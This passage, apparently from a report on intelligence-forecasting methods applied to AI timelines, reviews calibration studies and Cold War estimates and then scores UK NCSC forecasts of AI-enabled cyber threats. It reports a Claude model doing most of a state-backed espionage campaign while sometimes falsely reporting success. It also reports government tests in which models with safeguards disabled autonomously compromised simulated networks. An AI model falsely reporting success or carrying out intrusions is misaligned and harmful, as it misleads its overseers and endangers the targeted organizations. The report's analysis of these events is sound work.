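The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The difference comes from splitting the score into three parts:

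Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is greatest when half the events happen. The analysts scored 0.182 for discrimination out of a possible 0.240, or 76%. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, the best forecasters scored about 20%.

Calibration was also good, with a typical error of 12.7 percentage points. Most of that error was underconfidence. For example, when the analysts called events 75% likely, about 90% would have been more accurate. They were most underconfident on hard and important questions, whereas people are usually overconfident on hard ones. Mandel and Barnes suspect that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to managers and skeptical readers.

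Mandel and Barnes tried correcting the forecasts afterward by raising the odds to the power of 2.2. This turns 75% into 92% and would have cut the typical error to 4.2 points. They warn other organizations not to copy the correction without studying their own record. The same formula would turn this report's running example, a 31% chance by the end of 2028, into 15%, but nothing in the Canadian data justifies that change.

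Two later studies support the main result. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined forecasts that analysts had expressed only in words, and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed the whole program. They found, however, that the forecasts lost substantial accuracy if readers relied on their own interpretations of the probability words. A division's measured accuracy can therefore overstate the accuracy of the forecasts as its readers understand them.

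Good forecasters are not always underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that forecasters were slightly overconfident, by about 3%. Training and teamwork together reduced this to 1%.

### American reports against a prediction market

The American evidence is less flattering and harder to interpret. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market in which analysts used points to trade shares in possible events, and each share's price served as the event's probability. For *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner put to the market 99 questions drawn from 41 well-regarded reports published between October 2012 and May 2014.

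The reports gave likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. Those probabilities were 42 percentage points from the outcome on average, compared with 30 for the market. The market's newer information probably does not explain its advantage, because the advantage was smaller when more time had passed since the report.

Mandel (2019), in the commentary *Too soon to tell*, objects that the test may have measured the five readers' own forecasting skill. The readers gave their own forecasts before opening each report, and these were about as accurate as the market's, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against the market's 0.188. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports. Some similarity is natural, because both concern the same event. But with only five readers, the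 study cannot show how much of the error was in the reports.

The reports were unclear. At least two readers interpreted the forecasts for 83 questions, and on 22 of them their interpretations differed by 50 points or more. An official would have struggled to act sensibly on such a forecast, even if the analysis behind it was good.

Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures also imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% every time would have been useless, because it would have missed every event that mattered, but its average error of about 18 percentage points would have been smaller than that of either the reports or the market. This suggests that both methods overestimated the chance of change. When readers thought a report implied a 60–80% chance, the event happened in 8 of 24 cases.

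The reports seem to have been more useful for their reasoning than for their forecasts. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of those cases their forecasts became more accurate. An AI estimate should therefore explain what drives its forecast, so that readers who reject the forecast can still use the analysis.

### Which forecasts get scored

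The accuracy score for the Canadian analysts covers less than half of their judgments. Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 and dropped some at each stage.

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts with no "if" attached | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts left after minor exclusions | 1,514 |

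Vague forecasts may well be worse than clear ones, so Mandel and Barnes tested how including the vague forecasts they had excluded would change the Brier score. Giving partial marks where the outcome was unclear raised it to 0.090, and treating words such as "could" and "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both are still good scores. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* classed 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts as too imprecise to score, and its result also held when all 1,609 were treated as 50%.

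The Canadian study did not score conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgments. This omission matters more for AI because most AI timelines depend on a condition, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown. The study therefore offers no direct evidence about forecasts like these.

The forecasts also covered about a year at most. Accuracy was similar for periods under and over six months, but this is little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be over five years. Hetherington and Dear mention short horizons as one reason the Canadians did better than the experts in other studies.

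Mandel and Barnes do not count the forecasts that simply predicted things would stay as they were, so it is unclear how many there were. Both examples they give are of this kind. In one, the analysts thought it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. In the other, they were almost certain that distrust would stop two partners from forming a stronger alliance.

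An analyst can score well with no special knowledge by predicting continuity. If existing conditions persist nine times out of ten, an analyst who always gives continuity a 90% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09. The 2017 study gives some reason to think the Canadians did better than that. Their key judgments were as accurate as the rest, and their most certain forecasts did not discriminate as well as their less certain ones, which would be odd if easy questions explained the result. But key judgments can also be about continuity, so easy questions may still be the explanation.

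In AI, continuity usually means that a trend continues. A forecaster who extends last year's benchmark curve by six months will often be right, but will learn little about whether they could spot a plateau or a sudden acceleration. An office should compare its forecasters' scores with the score of a simple rule that extends the trend.

### Dates for new weapons

Forecasts of new Soviet weapons are closer to AI timelines, because analysts had to say years ahead when a technology would arrive. *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith 1969) describes how Abbot Smith, who succeeded Kent as chairman of the Board of National Estimates, tried to score all the NIEs and gave up. By his count they contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them so easy that he compared their average to a major league team's batting average "against a scrub outfit in a sandlot". He turned instead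 to the important weapons and other technical advances, including these five.

| Development | What the analysts wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1950: in service in 1953 | Appeared in 1954 |
| Hydrogen device | March 1953: a test was possible by mid-1955 | Tested in August 1953 |
| Intercontinental missile | October 1954: ready for series production about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | In service in 1960 |
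| Satellite | December 1955: possible by 1958. March 1957: possible by the end of the year | Launched in October 1957 |
| Defense against ballistic missiles | 1959: a first system was possible in 1963–1966 | Began operating in 1968 |

Smith concludes that no important new Soviet weapon had arrived without a forecast, and that when the dates were wrong, they were usually too early. His examples support the first claim better than the second. The bomber and the missile defense came later than forecast, but the hydrogen device came well within its forecast limit, and the intercontinental missile came three years before its main forecast date. Smith was also answering a senator's criticism and chose the examples himself. The forecast "possible by 1958" gives no probability, so nobody can tell how surprised the analysts should have been.

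Even so, analysts who understood the physics and followed the tests could often predict what was coming and when, to within a few years.

Forecasts of how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons were much less accurate. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Fewer than ten had them at the end of that decade, and nine have them today. Many more countries had the money and the engineers but chose not to build a bomb, some because of American security guarantees and others because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kennedy was partly arguing for that kind of restraint, so the outcome is not simply evidence that he forecast badly.

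### The missile gap

The same confusion between what a country could do and what it would do led to fears of a missile gap. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Over the next few years, American estimates projected that it could have hundreds of them in the early 1960s, far more than the expected American force. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

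According to Smith, the analysts had almost no hard information beyond the successful test. They relied mainly on the best American missile experts, who estimated how many missiles a country could manufacture in a given time after such a test. This estimate of industrial capacity became a forecast of the Soviet force because the analysts expected the Soviets to use much of it.

In June 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union probably had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. That summer, American reconnaissance satellites photographed enough of the likely sites to resolve the disagreement. On September 21, the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the following months. The midpoint had fallen by about three-quarters in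 under four months, and even the new estimate was probably too high.

The Soviets' first missile was huge and slow to fuel. They had built only a handful of launchers for it and were waiting for better designs. The engineers may have been right about what Soviet factories could have produced.

Senator Thomas Dodd later accused the agencies of falling for a hoax by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted about his missiles. Smith rejects that charge but accepts that the estimates were too high. He also accepts Dodd's complaint that later estimates of the Soviet missile force were far too low. Around 1970, the Soviet Union passed the American total of 1,054 intercontinental missiles and kept building. Smith calls projections of numbers the most precarious kind of estimate, especially those more than two or three years ahead.

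### Missiles in Cuba

The estimate on Cuba was wrong about a single decision, the Soviet Union's choice to put nuclear missiles on the island. Analysts knew in September 1962 that the Soviets were sending arms there, including anti-aircraft missiles. The first nuclear missiles had already arrived by the date of the estimate, September 19. In it, the analysts recognized that such missiles would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but argued that sending them would not fit past Soviet policy.

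The Director of Central Intelligence, John McCone, suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to protect something more valuable. According to the introduction to Kent's essays, McCone pressed for U-2 spy plane flights against his analysts' advice. On October 14, a U-2 photographed the missile sites.

Kent later defended the reasoning, arguing that the analysts had correctly seen that the move would be a serious mistake and that Khrushchev had made it anyway. His defense has some merit, since the Soviets did have to withdraw the missiles. But the analysts' job was to forecast what Khrushchev would do, and leaders make serious mistakes often enough that analysts should assign a probability to one.

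The wording made matters worse. Smith notes that the analysts never wrote that the Soviets would "probably" not send missiles. Their discussion was labored and full of doubt, yet it left an unmistakable impression that the missiles would not come. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, later remembered the estimate as advice given "without reservation". Smith suggests the analysts probably meant that the move was unlikely but dangerous enough that the government should prepare for it.

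Analysts could have said that in one sentence with a number, such as "There is a 15% chance that the Soviet Union will put nuclear missiles in Cuba this year, which is high enough to justify more reconnaissance flights." The forecast would still have received a poor Brier score of 0.72, but it would have given President Kennedy a reason to look for missiles.

### Checking a draft for the same errors

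Some evidence suggests that good analytic practice improves accuracy, though it does not guarantee it. Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide studied assessments that Dutch military analysts wrote in training (*Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies*, 2025). More rigorous assessments were more often right, but rigor was less strongly linked to the precision of the probabilities. The checks below therefore target particular errors in the historical cases.

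**Mistaking capacity for deployment.** The missile experts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make, but nobody gave a separate probability that Soviet leaders would order them. An AI forecaster makes the same mistake by assuming that companies will use all the chips they could buy for training, or that a skill shown in a test is already in use across the economy. Forecasters can catch this by looking for each place where a draft concludes that something will happen because it could, and giving the missing decision its own probability. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if companies build all the data centers they have planned, and a 20% chance if they don't. If there is an even chance that they will build them all, the forecast should be 40%, rather than the 60% that comes from assuming they will.

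**Assuming that others reason as we do.** The analysts thought the risks in Cuba would deter Khrushchev because the same risks would have deterred them. Someone forecasting AI may assume that no company would release a system it did not understand, or that China's government wants superintelligence for the same reasons as a laboratory in San Francisco. Before forecasters write that an actor "would not" do something, someone who did not work on the draft should make the best case for doing it, using that actor's own statements and incentives. The forecasters should then estimate the probability that the actor finds the case convincing.

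Estimates can go wrong by relying on sources with a stake in the answer. The Air Force argued that the Soviets had many missiles while it wanted more of its own. AI companies also have a stake, and they hold much of the evidence. Analysts can recalculate the forecast without any evidence that comes only from an interested party. If a 50% chance falls to 25%, analysts should report the drop, because half the figure depends on that party. Interested sources may still be right, so the lower number should not automatically replace the forecast.

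**Overcorrecting after an error.** American estimates of Soviet missiles went from much too high to much too low. Smith does not claim that embarrassment over the first error caused the second, and another possible explanation is that analysts believed the Soviets would settle for a smaller force than America's. Iraq is a clearer case, since analysts who had missed a nuclear program before 1991 were determined not to miss another. Mandel and Barnes borrow the phrase "accountability ping-pong" to describe how agencies blamed for one kind of error go on to commit the opposite one. Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026 may now be tempted to overestimate it.

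A forecaster's past revisions can show whether they overreact to news or react too slowly. If forecasts use the evidence properly, the direction of one revision shouldn't help predict the direction of the next. Suppose an office has revised its chance of an event by 2030 twelve times. It is probably overreacting if nine of the revisions reversed the one before, and probably reacting too slowly if nine continued in the same direction. Twelve revisions are too few to prove either, but they are enough to start a discussion.

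**Clinging to the previous line.** Smith gives the example of a sentence that might have begun, in 1958, "Since no change is to be expected in the Sino-Soviet relationship". He thinks hardly anyone would have questioned it, though the alliance between China and the Soviet Union was about to break down. The CIA likewise repeated its dates for the first Soviet atomic bomb after the bomb had exploded. Hetherington and Dear describe how a prediction becomes the baseline once a staff has publicly committed to it, and people then look for evidence that supports it. To check for this, the drafters can give the evidence to someone who has not seen the last estimate's figure and ask for a fresh one. If the new figure is far from the draft's, the drafters should explain why the draft's is better.

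These checks can conflict. An office worried about either overcorrecting or clinging to its old forecast may make the opposite mistake. Comparing a new forecast with the record of past revisions helps show which mistake is the greater risk at the time.

### How far the record applies to transformative AI

There is a good case for pessimism about forecasts of transformative AI. The Canadian analysts forecast at most a year ahead, about a region they followed every day, and many of the questions resembled earlier ones. The arrival of transformative AI is a single event with no precedent, and it may be years away. Smith was wary of projecting even the number of missiles, a familiar weapon, beyond two or three years. When American analysts were asked about possible changes, they seem to have expected far too many.

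Jeremy Levin, writing in the same issue of RIEAS's journal as the Dutch study, argues that the fewer past cases analysts have, the less they can rely on quantified probability. He would have them map the arguments for a judgment and rate how certain the reasoning is, separately from the probability they communicate to readers. Such a map would be useful for AI forecasts because it shows which premise the judgment depends on most. Officials would still need odds, however. An official deciding whether to pay for safeguards must act as if the event had some probability, and it is better to get that number from someone who has studied the question.

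The arrival of transformative AI will also reveal little about who was good at forecasting it. If one office gave it a 30% chance by the end of 2028, another gave it 60%, and it happens by then, the evidence favors the second office by only two to one. Telling good forecasters from bad ones takes many questions. If one forecaster gives each event in a set a 70% chance, another gives each 50%, and 70% is correct, it takes about 36 independent questions on average before the evidence favors the first forecaster by twenty to one.

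The best reply to the pessimists is that AI supplies many such questions, including next quarter's benchmark scores, the length of the tasks AI can complete, the results of outside assessments of research speed, and companies' spending on computing power. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters who received training and regular feedback stayed well calibrated over three years of a tournament. As information came in, their confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy.

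The record of short-range AI forecasts is mixed but informative. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress, superforecasters most of all, and anyone relying on them can now take that into account. But the 36 questions in the calculation would have to be more varied than the ones in this record. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten correct forecasts about ten benchmarks may amount to two or three independent successes.

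Accurate forecasts of the nearer steps also don't show that the forecast of the last step is accurate. Suppose an estimate breaks the path to an event by 2030 into three steps. AI first doubles the speed of AI research (80%), then triples it (70% if the first step happens), and then learns to do all other office work (50% if the second step happens). The chance of the event is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. A good forecasting record can support the first two figures within a year or two, but nobody has a record on the third. If reasonable people put the third figure anywhere from 20% to 80%, the chance of the event ranges from 11% to 45%.

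That range is wide, but a planner can still learn from it that the event is neither negligible nor expected and that most of the uncertainty is in one step. Some critics of prediction would rather have governments spend the money on reacting quickly, but CNAS (2017), an American security think tank, calls this a false choice because forecasts can help an organization react. For AI, an office that has forecast the first two steps will notice sooner if they arrive early and can start preparing for the third.

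### When an estimate changes what it describes

A government that acts on a forecast may prevent the event, and the forecaster then looks wrong. Hetherington and Dear raise this problem for military predictions, and Smith raises it for NIEs. A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. If a government believes a rival is racing ahead, it may speed up its own program, and the rival may then speed up in response.

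The missile gap provides some evidence that uncertainty about an adversary's plans can lead both sides to build more weapons. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles when he took office, and that there was no evidence that it planned to use its full capacity to build more. But the United States could not be certain, so it insured itself with a major buildup. McNamara thought that the United States had ended up with a larger force than it needed, and that the later Soviet buildup was partly a reaction to the American one.

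McNamara was defending his own decisions and arguing against a large missile defense system, so he had reasons to tell the story this way. The American buildup had other causes too, including pressure from Congress and the armed services. It also continued after the satellite photographs had disproved the gap, which suggests that the mistaken count mattered less than fear of what the Soviets might still build. Estimates of Soviet capacity had encouraged that fear.

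An overestimate of a rival's spending can become partly true when countries respond to each other. Suppose country A overestimates country B's spending on AI by $10 billion, and each country matches half of any increase it sees in the other. A starts by adding $5 billion. B sees this and adds $2.5 billion, A responds with another $1.25 billion, and so on, until A has added about $6.7 billion and B about $3.3 billion. A third of the spending that A wrongly believed in now exists, and A's analysts may take it as proof that they were right.

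If American or Chinese analysts estimate that the other country will probably reach some AI capability within a year, their government may relax safety rules or push its companies to move faster. The other country's analysts will see the result, even if the estimate is secret.

Analysts should not lower a forecast to avoid setting off an unnecessary race. That would shape a judgment around a preferred policy and leave the government unprepared if the rival were close. But they can make such a race less likely by separating what the rival could do from what it will probably do, and by stating the low end of the range as prominently as the high end. The missile dispute ended when someone could count the launchers, so analysts should also name the evidence that would show that the rival is holding back.

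The timing forecast should include its assumptions about how officials will respond to it. An office might give a 40% chance that a rival will reach a capability by the end of 2028 if American policy stays the same, and a 55% chance if the United States starts a crash program. Officials can then see that the program might lead the rival to reach the capability sooner. If the government starts the program, the office can score the 55% forecast and set the other aside.

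## Official estimates of AI capability compared with events

A British agency has already published forecasts about AI in the language of intelligence estimates, and some of their deadlines have passed. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps protect British networks, issued *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on January 24, 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on May 7, 2025. Both use PHIA's probability yardstick. Although they concern cyber attacks rather than the arrival of transformative AI, the analysts faced similar difficulties. The technology was changing quickly, much of the evidence was secret, and readers had to plan anyway.

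### The judgments and their deadlines

The table lists the main dated judgments, with the ranges that the UK Government published for the yardstick in March 2025.

| Published | Judgment | Deadline as written | Term and official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | "Over the next two years" | Almost certain (about 95% to under 100%) |
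| January 2024 | Unskilled attackers will gain significantly in simple operations such as targeted phishing | "To 2025" | Almost certain (about 95% to under 100%) |
| January 2024 | Easier access for novices will add to the global ransomware threat | "Over the next two years" | Likely (about 55–75%) |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI | "Before 2025" | Unlikely (about 25–35%) |
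| May 2025 | AI tools will make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses | "By 2027" | Almost certain (about 95% to under 100%) |
| May 2025 | Intrusions will grow through better versions of existing techniques, not new kinds of attack | "To 2027" | Highly likely (about 80–90%) |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defenses lag or stay the same | "By 2027" | Realistic possibility (about 40% to under 50%) |
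| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed | "To 2027" | Unlikely (about 25–35%) |
| May 2025 | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defense | "By 2027" | Remote chance (above 0% to about 5%) |

"Before 2025" is a clear deadline, but "to 2027" could mean up to the first day of 2027 or the last. In early December 2026, the judgment on full automation therefore had either four weeks or almost thirteen months left.

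Neither assessment gives an Analytical Confidence Rating for any judgment, although the UK Government describes using these ratings alongside the yardstick as standard. Readers cannot tell which judgments depend on secret reports and which depend on general reasoning about technology.

The second assessment also changed an important view without pointing it out, so readers had to compare the two papers to notice. In 2024, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers primarily with social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. In 2025, it expected the most significant development to come from using AI to find and exploit software flaws. Events have supported the later view. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating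 system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. A British government trial of AI on its own networks found hundreds of possible security problems.

### The breakthrough that the 2024 assessment left out

The 2024 assessment "assumes no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" over the two years it covers. Its glossary defines transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. The analysts followed good practice by stating the assumption, asking readers to keep it under review, and warning that a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and the exploitation of unknown flaws.

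They did not say how likely a breakthrough was. Their probabilities therefore apply only if there is none, while a planner has to prepare for both cases. The overall chance of an event is

P(event) = (1 − *b*) × P(event without a breakthrough) + *b* × P(event with a breakthrough)

where *b* is the chance of a breakthrough. Suppose that a breakthrough would raise the chance of some advanced attack to 90%. The table shows the overall chance for two judgments, one that the analysts put at 30% without a breakthrough and one that they put at 3%.

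| Chance of a breakthrough | "Unlikely" judgment (30%) becomes | "Remote chance" judgment (3%) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 7% |
| 10% | 36% | 12% |
| 20% | 42% | 20% |

A 20% chance of a breakthrough raises the estimate from "unlikely" to a "realistic possibility". The smaller probability changes far more in proportion. A 10% chance of a breakthrough quadruples it, and about three-quarters of the new figure comes from the breakthrough case, which the analysts left out. Assumptions like this one therefore distort low probabilities the most, and those are the judgments that look safest to ignore.

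The sentence probably did little harm in January 2024, because few forecasters expected transformative AI within two years. A 2% chance of a breakthrough would have raised the 30% figure by about one point. In an estimate that ran to 2030, the same sentence would exclude most of what the reader wanted to know.

The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to score. "A breakthrough in transformative AI" could mean the arrival of such AI or a discovery that brings it closer. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Someone could call o1 the excluded breakthrough to defend a failed judgment, or ordinary progress to claim credit for a successful one. The assumption, like the forecast event, needs a test for whether it held and someone to apply that test.

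The 2025 assessment replaces the assumption with the sentence "Technical surprise is likely," which means a 55–75% chance on the yardstick. Few official papers are so candid, but the assessment doesn't make clear whether its other probabilities already allow for a surprise. For example, it gives full automation a 30% chance. Assuming a 65% chance of a surprise, that figure could combine a 10% chance of full automation without a surprise and about a 41% chance with one. But if the 30% applies only without a surprise, and a surprise would raise it to 60%, the overall chance is about 50%. The NCSC could have added a sentence saying which it meant.

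### Automated attacks, real and simulated

Later events test the judgment about full automation most directly. The NCSC explained this judgment by saying that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop".

In September 2025, four months after the assessment, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its Claude model. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. The model sometimes falsely reported success, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to full automation. Anthropic held the records and had a commercial interest in how the campaign was portrayed,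 and outside researchers complained that it had given them little to check.

If the account is accurate, the judgment was correct, because people were still involved. But the margin was narrow, and the word "fully" obscures this because a campaign that is 90% automated is scored the same as one carried out entirely by hand. A forecast of the share of the work AI would do in the most automated known attack would have shown readers how quickly the gap was closing.

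The evidence for complete automation comes from laboratory tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures the length, in units of time, of the cyber tasks that AI models can finish on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models tested later exceeded both trends. Over the twenty months from the NCSC's assessment to the end of 2026, doubling every eight months would multiply the length by about 6, and every 4.7 months by about 19.

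AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. On December 1, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised a hardened network without human help in every run they completed, and AISI had not planted a way in. The median cost for the newer model was $168. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" the same day. The NCSC used stronger language in the title of its post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

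The test conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real attacker has to obtain an unrestricted model and evade defenders, and may also prefer to keep a person in charge because a mistake could expose the operation. The test shows what the models can do, but not how often anyone will attempt such an attack or how often it will succeed.

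Reports of real attacks have changed much less. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that most successful attacks on British organizations in the year to August 2026 still used familiar methods. At large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways. Martin adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws.

The NCSC wrote that the "development" of fully automated attacks was unlikely, which could refer to the ability to carry out such attacks or to their use. It also did not say when in 2027 the forecast period ended. Whether the forecast was right depends on both points.

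| What has to happen | If the deadline is the start of 2027 | If the deadline is the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is able to carry out such an attack | Arguably happened in December 2026, with the extra starting access as the main reservation | Very likely to have happened |
| Someone carries out such an attack on a real target | Not established by Anthropic's case or the NCSC's annual review | Open |

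The analysts probably meant the second row, since the next sentence of the assessment is about attackers. But their reason was about ability: they thought attackers would *need* to stay involved. The December test has badly weakened that claim, even if no real attack has yet contradicted the forecast. Anyone checking an estimate should score its reasons as well as its outcomes, because a reason often proves wrong before the forecast does, which gives the office time to revise the probability.

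### When something "unlikely" happens

The NCSC judged it "unlikely" that a fully automated attack would hit a real target before the deadline. On the British scale, "unlikely" means about 30%, so about three in ten of the events that a well-calibrated agency describes this way will happen. An attack would therefore prove the NCSC wrong only if it had said that none would happen, although newspapers would probably report that it was wrong anyway.

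The two assessments use "unlikely" only once each, which is too few cases to show whether 30% was a good figure. If each event had a 30% chance and the two were independent, there was a 51% chance that at least one would happen. With ten such events, the chance of at least one happening is 97%, but the chance of six or more happening is only 5%, so six would be good evidence that the agency was underestimating attackers.

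The first "unlikely" event seems not to have happened so far. In May 2025, the NCSC still said attackers were using AI to improve existing techniques and for "basic malware generation", which suggests that it had seen no sign of the more advanced uses by the end of 2024. However, the NCSC never defined "more advanced", and a state could have secretly used AI in such ways. The agency deserves some credit for this judgment, but a sceptic could dispute that.

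Kent worried that the word "unlikely" makes an important 30% chance too easy to dismiss, and an official could have ignored this threat for that reason. But the NCSC recommended preparation, and it wrote in the 2025 assessment that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience for the coming decade.

### Why so many "almost certain" judgments earned little credit

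The two assessments express certainty far more often than doubt. "Almost certain" or "almost certainly" appears nine times in the first and nineteen times in the second, where several uses repeat the key judgments. Most of these statements have probably come true, but that is weak evidence of the writers' skill.

If a rival with no special knowledge had given a 90% chance to every statement that the NCSC put at 97%, each one that came true would be evidence in the NCSC's favor by just 97 to 90. Ten successes in a row would favor the NCSC by about two to one, while a single failure would favor the rival by more than three to one. An office that makes many such statements therefore gains little credibility when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong, unless it applies the term to things that other people doubt.

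Few people doubted in January 2024 that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, and the claim is almost impossible to test because it gives no amount. The obvious check is to count incidents. The NCSC recorded 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. Constantin gives 80 for the year to August 2026. By that measure, the first assessment looked excellent in 2025, but the second now looks wrong.

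Neither conclusion would be fair, because the NCSC judged how much AI adds, and nobody can observe the same year without AI. Better defenses could also have reduced the number of incidents while AI was making attackers more productive. In addition, the NCSC counts only the incidents it learns about.

The NCSC has also judged its own forecast. In December 2024, eleven months after the first assessment, NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that criminals were "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". The NCSC press release repeated the forecast's wording almost exactly and then mentioned the January assessment. The agency may well have had secret evidence for this claim, but it gave outsiders no figures to show that the forecast had come true.

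Some of the other judgments can be settled, at least in principle.

| Judgment | Can anyone settle it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The time between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation, already down to days, will fall further (almost certain) | Yes, by comparing dated records | Needs a before-and-after figure |
| Attacks will grow through existing techniques, not new ones (highly likely) | Partly, from incident records | Supported by the NCSC's 2026 figures |
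| AI will add to the ransomware threat (likely) | No, because any contribution would count | Probably true, with little credit |
| Very capable states have enough malware to train an AI on it (realistic possibility) | Only with secret intelligence | Unknown to the public |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defenses lag (realistic possibility) | No, without a measure of "vulnerable" and "lag" | Cannot be scored |
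| Everyone will have AI for cyber defense by 2027 (remote chance) | Yes, because one organization without it is enough | Almost bound to be right |

The last judgment was as easy to make as the "almost certain" ones, though the strong term "remote chance" makes it sound bold. Universal access to any technology within two years would be extraordinary. The judgment about the time before exploitation could have been one of the most useful in the assessment if it had included a number, such as a 60% chance that the median time would fall below one day by the end of 2026.

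Forecasts of transformative AI can go wrong in the same way. "AI will almost certainly be more capable in 2028" is true but too obvious to be useful. An office that pads an estimate with such sentences may build a good accuracy record without showing that it can forecast anything difficult.

### How the wording changed after publication

Public statements about the assessments sometimes left out the probability words. Tech Monitor reported that when the minister Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment, he said it showed that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. The assessment had said "almost certainly", so his wording changed the meaning only slightly.

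The NCSC itself made a larger change. The assessment warned of "a risk" that AI developers would put a fast release ahead of security. That phrase gives no probability and is not on the yardstick, although the assessment says that the NCSC uses the yardstick for every judgment. In the press release, the NCSC wrote that developers "will almost certainly" put speed first, which on the yardstick means a probability of 95% or more.

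Headlines again dropped the probability from an official estimate in November 2026. Constantin reports that the NCSC, in its annual review, judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. The headline of the agency's announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, described the country as "facing AI-powered attacks" within two years. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) had "will face" in the headline and "is likely to face" in the summary. Depending on which line they read, readers could have taken the chance to be 100% ("will"), 80–90% ("highly likely") or 55–75% ("likely"). Headlines have little room for qualifications, but "85% chance" is as short as "highly likely" and harder to drop by accident.

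### Newer estimates from Britain and the United States

In November 2026 the NCSC published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The annual review published the same month contains several judgments for 2028. Besides the one about ransomware, the NCSC thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, also judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

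In June, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, lectured at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives the agency's judgment at that time that, by 2028, attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. By November the term was "highly likely", but it referred to a single ransomware attack that uses AI-powered malware. One such attack is easier to achieve than exploitation at scale and should have the higher probability, so the stronger term does not by itself show that the NCSC had become more alarmed.

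The ransomware judgment improves on most of those from 2024 and 2025 because it names an event that either happens or doesn't. It still needs a definition of "AI-powered", since criminals might use AI only to write part of a program, and a clear deadline. The agency's headline suggests that "by 2028" extends well into that year, as two years from the announcement is November 2028. With those gaps filled, the judgment could read as follows.

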